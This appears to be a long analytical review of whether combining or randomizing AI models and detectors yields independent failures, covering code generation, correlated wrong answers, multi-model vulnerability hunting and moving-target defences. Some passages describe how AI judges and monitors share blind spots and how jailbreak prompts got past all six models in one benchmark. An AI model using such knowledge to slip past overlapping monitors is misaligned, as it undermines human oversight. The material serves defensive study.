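Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked them against 15 geometrical conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

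Every program was right on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced about 126 tests with multiple failures, a figure implied by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report.

All the common faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university don't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different result with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the possible arrangements. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

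About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones. If so, ordinary quality control would make the surviving failures more alike. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicted, not that it was useless. They also noted that their results came from one small application.

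Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment by giving the same specification to five coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs on their own. Between them, the agents used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

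The most widespread mistake was geometrical. Two of the 15 conditions concern the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in every language and in programs from several agents. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same tests, as did 55% of those from different agents.

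Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 ways of choosing three of the 48 programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. These averages are misleading on their own, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed and one bad program, which two better ones could easily outvote, accounted for more than half of all the failures.

Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. About 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The other trios failed about 416 times each on average, and none failed more than 419 times. We would expect this pattern if a trio can tolerate one member with the circle mistake but fails on the same few hundred tests whenever two members have it. The accepted programs written by OpenAI's Codex never failed, so choosing Codex would have worked better than voting, but a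 buyer would have needed the results of the million tests to know that.

### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

Results from a single specification may not generalize. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, excluding those too easy or too hard to be informative. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded any program that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

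On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of the improvement calculated for programs that fail independently.

| Source of the programs | Fraction of the possible gain, three voters | Fraction of the possible gain, five voters |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
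| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the most difference, and changing the instructions made very little. Results also depended on which models were combined. The two whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain with five voters, while one pair of weak models did worse with voting than without it.

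Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS reached 98% alone, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. This comparison matters to anyone buying an ensemble, because a vote can improve on its average member and still be worse than its best one. All twelve models were well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

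Programs that fail on different inputs can still have the same underlying weakness. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged within it. A defender who only counted the patterns would think these programs were much more diverse than they were.

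### When language models choose the same wrong answer

Most defensive AI classifies inputs rather than writing programs, so studies of how models answer questions are also relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on harder questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

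Two products with different brand names may use the same model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used a more detailed measure, which accounts for the probability a model gives to each answer and corrects for accurate models often agreeing because they are both right.

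A detector that can only answer "malicious" or "harmless" has only one way to be wrong about an attack, so two detectors that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. The important measure for such detectors is how often both miss, which the 60% figure doesn't capture. Agreement on wrong answers matters more for models that diagnose flaws or propose fixes, because a vote will approve a bad answer if enough models produce it.

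The same problem arises when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is checking, it marks the wrong answer as correct.

### How many independent models a group is worth

The formula given earlier for AI monitors puts the error variance of an average of N scores at σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N), where r is the correlation between any two errors. Independent errors would give σ²/N. Finding the number of independent models that would give the same variance yields

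effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

N models whose errors have pairwise correlation r count as N independent models when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. When r is above 0, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many models the defender adds.

| Correlation r | 3 models | 10 models | 40 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
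| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation r for small language models choosing between a true and a false answer to a question. Repeated runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten runs were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2.

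The researchers also had copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated market. Ten copies were right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Increasing the number of copies from five to 40 had no clear effect. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations because models learn the same misconceptions from people.

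*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested larger models on real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

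Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from how Spiro defines error, so it doesn't prove that the three models reason alike. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so all three forecasts for a question have the same outcome subtracted from them. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each picks a random number between 40% and 60% for events that happen half the time. Their guesses are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.99, because both are far too low whenever the event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't. All three models in Spiro's results also overestimated the chance of "yes", which is better evidence of a shared tendency.

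The formula is about averages, so it doesn't give the chance that every detector in a group misses an attack. By the formula, ten detectors of the first kind in the earlier example are equivalent to only 2.8 independent ones. Yet all ten would miss the same attack 0.003% of the time, much less often than two or three independent detectors would. A defender who raises the alarm when any detector flags something should therefore measure joint misses directly.

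### What makes models fail alike

Kim and colleagues estimated the separate effects of some possible causes. In the larger comparison, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. In the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2 points. Average agreement rates were 42% and 60%, so buying from a second company removes only a small part of the overlap.

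Studies disagree on whether more capable models are more likely to fail together. Kim and colleagues, like Goel and colleagues, found that more accurate models agree more on their mistakes, even when different companies built them. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. They suggest that strong models avoid the simple mistakes that weak ones share. The first finding is about whether two wrong answers match, and the second is about whether two programs fail the same tests. Two strong models could rarely fail together and still give the same wrong answer when they do. The second measurement is more relevant to a detector, but it comes from only twelve models writing contest programs.

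In the clearest experiment, Begin and colleagues compared models just before and just after preference tuning, the stage in which developers train a model to favor the better of two answers. The correlation between repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one about nine times larger. This is good evidence that tuning makes a model's own answers more uniform. It doesn't show whether tuning also makes different companies' models more alike, because the experiment compared copies of the same model.

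Making copies of a model behave differently is cheaper than obtaining another model, but the results are mixed. When Begin and colleagues gave each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making the model's answers more random also reduced the correlation, but at the highest setting accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. Nogueira and colleagues found that asking for unconventional solutions hardly changed which programs failed together.

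Shared training data is perhaps the most natural explanation, since leading models all learn from much of the same public internet, but it is also the hardest to test. Spiro lists it as one possible cause, alongside similar tuning and similar architectures, and leaves separating them to later work. The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate data, which neither Spiro nor Kim and colleagues did.

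### Correlated compared with what?

All these studies compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected under independence, and researchers disagree about how to calculate that baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can determine the result. They reanalyse data from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Garg co-wrote.

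Jo and colleagues object that some questions are harder than others. If two models both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, they will agree more than their overall accuracy predicts, even if they have nothing else in common. The researchers therefore used a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

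But allowing for difficulty can also hide a monoculture. We can tell which questions are hard only by seeing which ones the models get wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to have almost no excess correlation. Adding other companies' models revealed the similarity, because some of them could answer the questions that OpenAI's models missed. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

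Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the roughly 71 models in the smaller dataset are a monoculture. They concluded that some monoculture exists in the larger dataset, which has more varied, mostly open models. Those models fell into two groups that matched developer and model family better than subject strengths.

The dispute affects what a defender should do about joint failures more than how much those failures matter. In the worked example above, two detectors of the first kind fail independently for attacks of a given difficulty, so a baseline that adjusts for difficulty would show no excess correlation, but the pair would still miss 3.6% of attacks. If the overlap comes from training shared by one group of models, a model from outside the group may help. If the attacks are hard for every model of that type, another vendor's model will probably miss them too, and the defender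 needs a detector that works by a different method.

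## Does combining different models catch more attacks and flaws?

A defender who runs several detectors needs a rule for combining their results into one decision. The same three detectors can catch nearly every attack or only a fifth of them, depending on the rule.

### Three rules for the same verdicts

Suppose 100 of a million incoming files are malicious. Three detectors with independent errors each catch 60% of the malicious files and raise a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. The defender could block a file if any detector flags it, if a majority do, or only if all three do.

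The probability that all three detectors miss a malicious file is 0.4³ = 6.4%, so the "any" rule catches 94 of the 100. It also raises about 29,700 false alarms, nearly as many as the three detectors produce in total. The "all" rule catches only 0.6³ = 21.6% of the malicious files, but it blocks a harmless file only when all three detectors make a one-in-a-hundred error on it, which happens about once in a million files. A majority vote catches slightly more malicious files than a single detector, with 97% fewer false alarms.

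| Rule | Caught, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Caught, correlation 0.4 | False alarms, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 60 | 10,000 | 60 | 10,000 |
| Any of three flags | 94 | 29,700 | 80 | 21,800 |
| A majority flags | 65 | 300 | 63 | 4,200 |
| All three flag | 22 | 1 | 37 | 4,000 |

The last two columns assume that the three detectors give identical verdicts on a random 40% of files and err independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.4, the figure Begin and colleagues measured between small language models from different families. Under this assumption, the "any" rule catches 80 malicious files instead of 94. The vote catches almost as many as before but raises fourteen times as many false alarms. A defender who relies on voting to suppress false alarms therefore needs to know how often the detectors raise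 the same false alarm, as well as how often they miss the same attack.

Most detectors give each file a score and flag everything above a threshold, so a defender can also make a single detector catch more attacks by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. The extra catches from the "any" rule therefore don't by themselves show that combining detectors helps. A fair comparison is between the trio and one detector tuned to raise the same 29,700 false alarms. The trio does better only if its other members catch attacks that the tuned detector misses.

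The best rule depends on how easily someone can check an alarm. An email filter that used the "any" rule would block almost 20,000 more legitimate messages than a single detector to stop 34 more attacks, which few organisations would tolerate. Someone searching code for flaws can accept more false alarms, because a test can often confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it. Unchecked reports may still pile up.

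### What antivirus products gained from each other

Early studies of antivirus software found significant gains from using two products and raising the alarm if either one did. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-the-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, used VirusTotal to submit 1,599 malware samples to 32 antivirus products. Decoy machines had collected the samples over 178 days. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, extended the analysis of the same data to groups of more than two products and to how diversity shortens the time a system is at risk.

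Every sample was malicious, so the data could show extra detections but not extra false alarms. The products also differed from today's AI models. An antivirus engine that matches signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, may miss a file because its vendor hasn't seen that malware yet, so vendors that collect different samples can catch files the others miss. Combining AI models may help less when they have learned from much of the same data.

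### Three models search the same code

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a comparison of three AI models that searched for flaws in the same three widely used open-source projects, described in its press release *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026). The models were Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai lets anyone download. Using the same framework, they produced 446 reports, which filtering reduced to 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

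Echo's results fit the conclusion that one model isn't enough to find flaws, though Echo benefits from that conclusion because it sells a product that runs several leading models. GLM-5.3 cost about $22 to run, GPT-5.6 Sol $30 and Mythos $303, yet GLM-5.3 found confirmed issues that Mythos missed. If Echo had kept only issues that at least two models reported, it would have lost 100 of the 121.

Agreement wasn't a reliable sign of a real flaw either. Eight of the original reports came from all three models, and only one survived the filtering. Mitchell (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the filtering removed false positives, documented behaviour, flaws an attacker couldn't reach, and repeated reports. Some of the other seven may have been repeats, but a defender who trusted unanimous reports would still have gained little.

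Some of the 121 issues are not real flaws. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues that the models rated High or Critical. Thirteen didn't work, 11 did less damage than the model predicted, and 31 kept their rating. GLM-5.3, one of the three models being compared, wrote the exploits that Echo used to check all three models' findings. False reports could also make the models look more different than they are, if models are less likely to report the same false flaw than the same real one.

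Nohl's *Beyond Fable* describes a similar pattern in tests by the security consultancy SRLabs. Four models reviewed a financial web app and a voting app, and together they reported 53 categories of flaw. Only two categories appeared in all four models' results. Claude Opus 4.6 missed some flaws that other models found. GLM-5 found that the financial app was exposing bank identifiers, and Gemma 4, a small model running on a laptop, found permission checks that a programmer had disabled.

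SRLabs counted categories without confirming every flaw, and Gemma reviewed only the financial app. The models also worked from different instructions, because the smaller ones needed the job broken into steps. When SRLabs split a single long instruction into several shorter ones, Claude's count on the financial app rose from 22 to 43 and GLM-5's from 28 to 54. Some of the variety SRLabs found between models could therefore have come from the instructions.

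### Would a second run of one model do as well?

Echo ran each model only once on each project, so randomness could explain the low overlap. Language models make random choices as they work, and the same model can give different results on the same task. If two runs of Mythos differ as much as Mythos and GLM-5.3 do, the defender needs more runs rather than more models.

Repeated runs of the same model differ considerably. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeated the same test three times and found that no model was fully consistent, although Gemini came close. A newsletter from the training company PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. Combining a model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most models.

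The variation seems greatest for flaws that nobody has found yet. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared models' reports with those of Snyk Code, a conventional code scanner, over five identical runs. Of the flaws that both a model and the scanner reported, 85% appeared in all five of the model's runs. Only 14% of the models' additional reports appeared in every run, and half appeared just once. Some of those additional reports are probably false, but any undiscovered flaw that a model found would also be among them.

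Changing how a model searches can make an even larger difference. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two ways of using Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in open-source projects. One method assigned separate agents to particular parts of the code and found 21 flaws. The other let 45 agents coordinate through a shared forum and choose where to look, and found 266. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, 4% of all the flaws found. About half of the larger set lay outside the areas assigned to the first group, but excluding those flaws raises the overlap to only about 8%.

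The corresponding figure for an average pair of models in Echo's test is about 9%, assuming each model found roughly the same number of issues. One model using two search methods can therefore produce as little overlap as two models from different companies. The comparison is imperfect because a set of 21 can't overlap much with a set of 266, and more than half of the smaller set did appear in the larger one.

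Differences between models are sometimes too large to be explained by luck. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave five models eight attempts at finding each of two known flaws. When searching a whole file for the flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the right function all eight times, though usually not as its main finding. Claude Opus 4.6 missed it all eight times. If the two models were equally good, eight successes in 16 attempts would all come from the same model only about once in 6,400 experiments. On the second flaw, in FreeBSD, Opus pointed to the right function seven times and Qwen once.

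These strengths may depend on the test setup as well as the model. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, in a test by the company Vidoc, Opus 4.6 reproduced the same OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 failed every time. Opus failed every time in another company's test, so a defender can't assume that a model will miss the same flaws in a different setup.

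*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) comes closest to separating differences between models from luck. The study tested 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, each twice, on about 150 files from a real program. The runs found 265 confirmed flaws. None were public at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised published reports of them.

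The two runs of each combination shared 35% to 83% of their combined findings, so a second run of the same model increased the number of flaws found by 10% to 47%. The most productive combination found 60.4% of the 265 flaws in its two runs, and only other combinations found the remaining 39.6%. Of all the flaws, 14.3% were each found by only one model.

Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that complete coverage requires several models. Their figures are good evidence that models complement one another, but they compare two runs of the best combination with 48 runs overall, and more runs of the best combination would probably have found some of the flaws it missed. A fairer test would compare six runs of one model with one run each of six models, at equal total cost. Nogueira and colleagues made this kind of comparison for writing programs and found that voting among different models helped more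 than voting among copies of one model. If flaw finding is similar, adding a second model would help more than running the first model again, though the repeat run would still help somewhat.

For the price of running Mythos once in Echo's test, a defender could have run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times or GLM-5.3 about 14 times. Echo's results don't show which of these options would have found the most.

### Why finds differ when errors agree

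These results seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong answer, but the tasks were different. On a multiple-choice test, every model has to answer every question. A model searching a large program chooses which files to open and which attacks to consider, so it can miss a flaw it would easily have recognised if it had looked.

Smith gives an example from Echo's test, in which one project had a flaw that let a 512-byte input crash a service. Mythos found the flaw. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. Either model might still have found the flaw if someone had asked it to check those lines for the right kind of attack.

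Suppose a program has 300 flaws. Any of the available models would recognise 200 of them if it looked in the right place for the right problem, and none would ever recognise the other 100. In a single run, a model happens to examine a random quarter of the flaws closely enough to recognise any it can, so it finds 50. A second run also finds 50, including about 12 or 13 that the first run found. Only 14% of the flaws found across the two runs were found by both, even though the models' abilities were the same each time. If a researcher instead showed the models all 300 flaws one at a time, they would all recognise the same 200 and miss the same 100, so their errors would be perfectly correlated.

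The example holds whether the two runs use the same model or different ones, so low overlap between searches is weak evidence that the models have different blind spots.

Semgrep's results partly fit this explanation. Opus missed the OpenBSD flaw every time when given the whole file, but did as well as Qwen when given only the function containing the flaw. Most of the difference between the two had therefore been in which parts of the file they examined. Gemini missed the flaw all eight times even when given only the function, so models can also differ in how well they recognize a flaw.

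### How many flaws did every model miss?

Low overlap also suggests that many flaws remain unfound. Biologists use similar reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If they mark 50 fish, release them, and later find that 5 of another 50 fish have marks, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of the population, which makes the total about 500. For two searches that find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimate is

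total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If Echo's three models each had the same chance of finding any given issue, and their finds were independent, the best fit is a total of about 290 issues, with each model finding about one in six. On average, that would produce about 100 issues found by only one model, 20 found by two and one found by all three, which is almost exactly what Echo reported. Three independent random searches would therefore be enough to explain Echo's results, even if the models had no complementary strengths.

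By this estimate, all three models missed about 170 issues, but the figure is rough. If a quarter of the issues reported by only one model were false, the estimated total would fall from 290 to about 200. The estimate would also be too high if each model concentrated on a different part of the code, because that would reduce the overlap between their findings. It would be too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because the models would overlap on the easy ones.

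The method also can't account for flaws that no model can recognise. In the example with 300 flaws, two searches that each find 50 and share 12.5 on average give an estimate of 200. The estimate leaves out the other 100 flaws because neither search could find them.

A test with known flaws gives more direct evidence that models miss a lot. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) compared 25 model configurations on 231 flaws that people had confirmed in an open-source program. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol at a high reasoning setting, found 71, or 30.7%. Twenty of the configurations found fewer than 20%. Echo's implied rate of one in six is consistent with these results. Ubl and Dodds work for Vercel, which sells access to many of the models tested, but the low scores don't make its products look good.

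A defender who fixes everything that one search finds may therefore leave most of a program's flaws in place. Echo warns that an attacker using a different model could find the remaining flaws. An attacker who runs the defender's own model again could also find them.

### Does Microsoft's system work because its models differ?

MDASH, Microsoft's flaw-finding system, uses different combining rules at different stages. It first analyses the code and its history to find where an attacker might get in. Specialised agents then search for flaws, and the system keeps every report, which amounts to the "any" rule. Next, other agents argue for and against each report. The system merges duplicates and finally tries to prove each remaining flaw by running an input that triggers it.

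In Microsoft's interview *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who leads the company's FORGE security research lab, describes the debate stage. One agent plays a software developer who insists that the program is behaving as intended, and another plays someone trying to exploit it. When the agents disagree, the majority prevails, but the system marks the disputed report as less certain and spends more effort checking it, rather than simply discarding it. This avoids the main weakness of voting, which would discard a real flaw that only one model had noticed.

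MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a private device driver, which no model could have seen in training, and raised no false alarms. It also rediscovered 96% of 28 past flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another. On CyberGym, a public test of 1,507 real flaws, it scored 88.45%, about five percentage points above the next system. The test gave MDASH a description of each flaw, so the score measures how well it can reproduce known flaws rather than find new ones.

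None of these results isolates the benefit of using different models. Microsoft attributes much of the performance to the system around the models and describes each model as just one input. Kim says that a general agent catches more than half of the flaws. The specialised agents look for particular kinds of flaw that the general agent tends to miss. Much of MDASH's variety therefore comes from giving agents different instructions, which a defender could do with a single model.

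Other evidence supports Microsoft's emphasis on the surrounding system, at least for weaker models. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models better instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect. This raised a score that counts flaws by severity by 86% for a small model but only 2% for GPT-5.5, a leading model at the time. To measure the value of model diversity, Microsoft could run MDASH with the same agents and budget but only one model. Microsoft says switching models takes one settings change, so the experiment should be fairly easy.

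### When every model faces the same input

A content filter has to judge every message it receives, so its task is more like taking a multiple-choice test than searching through code. The low overlap between flaw finders is therefore a poor guide to how much a second model would help a filter.

Repairing a known flaw is also a fixed task, but combining models seems to help less there. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested models on 15 real flaws and 41 artificial ones. Several models usually fixed the same real flaws, and hardly any model fixed a flaw that no other model fixed. The paper concluded that combining the models would add little. They included GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, which are far behind current systems, so the result may not hold today.

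Results are more mixed for classifying short pieces of code. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested whether models could tell if code samples contained a flaw, and found that different models got different samples right, as did versions of the same model saved at different points in training. A defender might therefore get some useful variety without buying a second model, even when every detector examines the same code.

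Bouchard (2026) reports much less encouraging results for prompts that try to make an AI system misbehave. In *Cross-model OWASP LLM benchmark*, Bouchard sent 337 attack prompts to six leading models. Every attack got past at least one model, and 197 of them (58%) got past all six. An "any" rule would therefore have caught 140 attacks and an "all" rule none. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person's mailing-list post and concerns general models rather than dedicated filters. If dedicated filters miss the same attacks this often, adding more of them would still let most attacks through, whichever rule the defender chose.

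## Does random choice among models stop an attacker who adapts?

A defender can run one randomly chosen model from an ensemble on each input instead of running them all. This takes less compute and removes the fixed target that most evasion attacks rely on. But an attacker who knows about the random choice can look for a file that evades every model, or keep trying until one gets through.

### A game with two detectors

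Suppose a defender has two malware detectors, A and B, and an attacker has two altered files. The first file gets past only A, and the second gets past only B. If the attacker knows that the defender always uses A, the first file succeeds every time. If the defender instead flips a coin to choose a detector for each incoming file, either file succeeds half the time, and the attacker can do no better even by knowing everything except how the coin will land.

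The benefit disappears if the attacker finds a file that gets past both detectors, because the coin then makes no difference. Real evasions usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose the defender picks with equal chances among n detectors, and the attacker has a file that always beats one of them and beats each of the others with probability t. One attempt succeeds with probability

(1 + (n − 1)t)/n.

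If t is zero, ten detectors cut the attacker's chance to 10%. If t is 0.5, they cut it only to 55%, and no number of detectors can bring it below 50%.

So far the attacker has had only one attempt. If failed attempts have no consequences, the attacker can resend the same file until the system happens to choose a detector that the file evades. With two detectors, this takes two attempts on average if the file evades only one of them. With ten, it takes ten. Failed evasions often have no consequences, unlike wrong guesses at a memory address.

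Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker permanently blocked with probability d. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability p/(p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that a failure gets the attacker blocked | Eventual success, two detectors | Eventual success, ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% |

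The table assumes that evasions never transfer between models. Even then, randomization only delays an attacker who is never blocked. It becomes much more valuable when the defender notices failed attempts and can act on them, which is hard if the attacker can open a new account after each failure.

The defender could also flip the coin once and keep the result secret. An attacker with only the first file would then have a 50% chance of never succeeding, however often they sent it. By contrast, a detector that makes a new random choice at each attempt, and catches a certain file 99% of the time, has only a 37% chance of catching it 100 times in a row. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the extra risk from choosing again each time the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives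 in.

A permanent choice has its own weakness because the attacker can study a fixed target. An attacker who has both files needs 1.5 attempts on average and never more than two.

### Systems that switch between models

Morphence (Amich and Eshete, 2021) is one of several moving-target systems that researchers have built for classifiers. It starts with one trained image classifier and makes ten altered copies. It adds random noise to each copy's parameters, then retrains each copy on a different set of shifted or rotated images to restore its accuracy. It also puts some of the copies through adversarial training, which means training them on evasions labeled with the correct answers. After 1,000 queries, the system replaces all ten copies with a new pool prepared in advance.

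Morphence runs each image through all ten copies and returns the most confident answer, rather than choosing a copy at random. The same image therefore gets the same answer until the pool changes. The randomness is in how Morphence makes each pool.

Amich and Eshete tested Morphence on handwritten digits and on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The table shows the percentage of images each system classified correctly. For the photographs, nine of Morphence's ten copies had adversarial training.

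| Images and attack | Ordinary model | One model with adversarial training | Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 99.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Digits, fast gradient attack | 10.0 | 42.4 | 71.4 |
| Digits, Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.8 |
| Digits, repeated queries | 29.0 | 59.4 | 97.8 |
| Photographs, no attack | 83.6 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| Photographs, fast gradient attack | 20.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
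| Photographs, Carlini-Wagner attack | 1.3 | 1.3 | 40.9 |
| Photographs, repeated queries | 39.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 |

Morphence's strong results against the Carlini-Wagner attack came from an easier test than an adaptive attack. For that attack and the fast gradient attack, the attacker had full access to the original model but none to the copies that gave the answers. The results therefore show that Carlini-Wagner evasions transferred poorly from the original to its copies. In the repeated-query attack, the attacker probed Morphence itself, and on photographs Morphence did only about four percentage points better than a single model with adversarial training.

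Amich and Eshete also tested whether replacing all ten models in the pool stopped old evasions from working. They found evasions by querying the first pool and replayed them against the next four pools. About 13% of the evasions still worked on digits and about 79% on photographs, so replacing the models did little to stop replayed evasions on photographs.

Shared origins probably explain much of this. Retraining the copies on differently transformed photographs reduced the transfer of query-based evasions between them only from 84% to 78%. With ten models and t = 0.78, the formula above gives an attacker an 80% chance of success even if the defender picks at random. In pools of four copies, transfer was lowest when two or three had adversarial training and rose again when all four did, because the copies had become more alike.

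*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) later added a detector for unusual inputs. The system sends suspicious images to the copies with adversarial training and ordinary ones to the copies that are most accurate on normal images. The defence therefore relies more on recognising an attack and less on the attacker's uncertainty.

### Why a fair coin is often the wrong choice

Choosing between detectors with equal odds works badly when one is much weaker than the other. Suppose evasions built for detector A beat it 40% of the time, evasions built for detector B beat it 80% of the time, and neither kind works on the other detector. If the defender flips a fair coin, the attacker will target B and succeed 40% of the time, which is no better for the defender than always using A. If the defender instead picks A at random two-thirds of the time, either kind of evasion succeeds only about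 27% of the time.

Even this gain can disappear if evasions transfer between models. If evasions built for A also beat B at least 40% of the time, the defender can't do better than using A for everything.

*StratDef* applies this reasoning to malware detection. It starts with a large set of candidate models, such as neural networks and decision trees, some with adversarial training. It scores each one on accuracy and errors under different intensities of attack, then keeps either the highest scorers or the best of each kind. It then sets the probability of using each model. One method solves a game between attacker and defender, and another gives higher-ranked models higher probabilities. With four models, for example, the second method would use them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time.

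In the tests, both methods beat picking models with equal probability. Choosing the best of each kind gave slightly better results than choosing the top scorers regardless of kind, which suggests that variety helped. But the game-theoretic method used at most 30% of the selected models against the strongest attacker. Adding models makes the system harder to predict but also increases the chance of drawing one that the attacker can beat.

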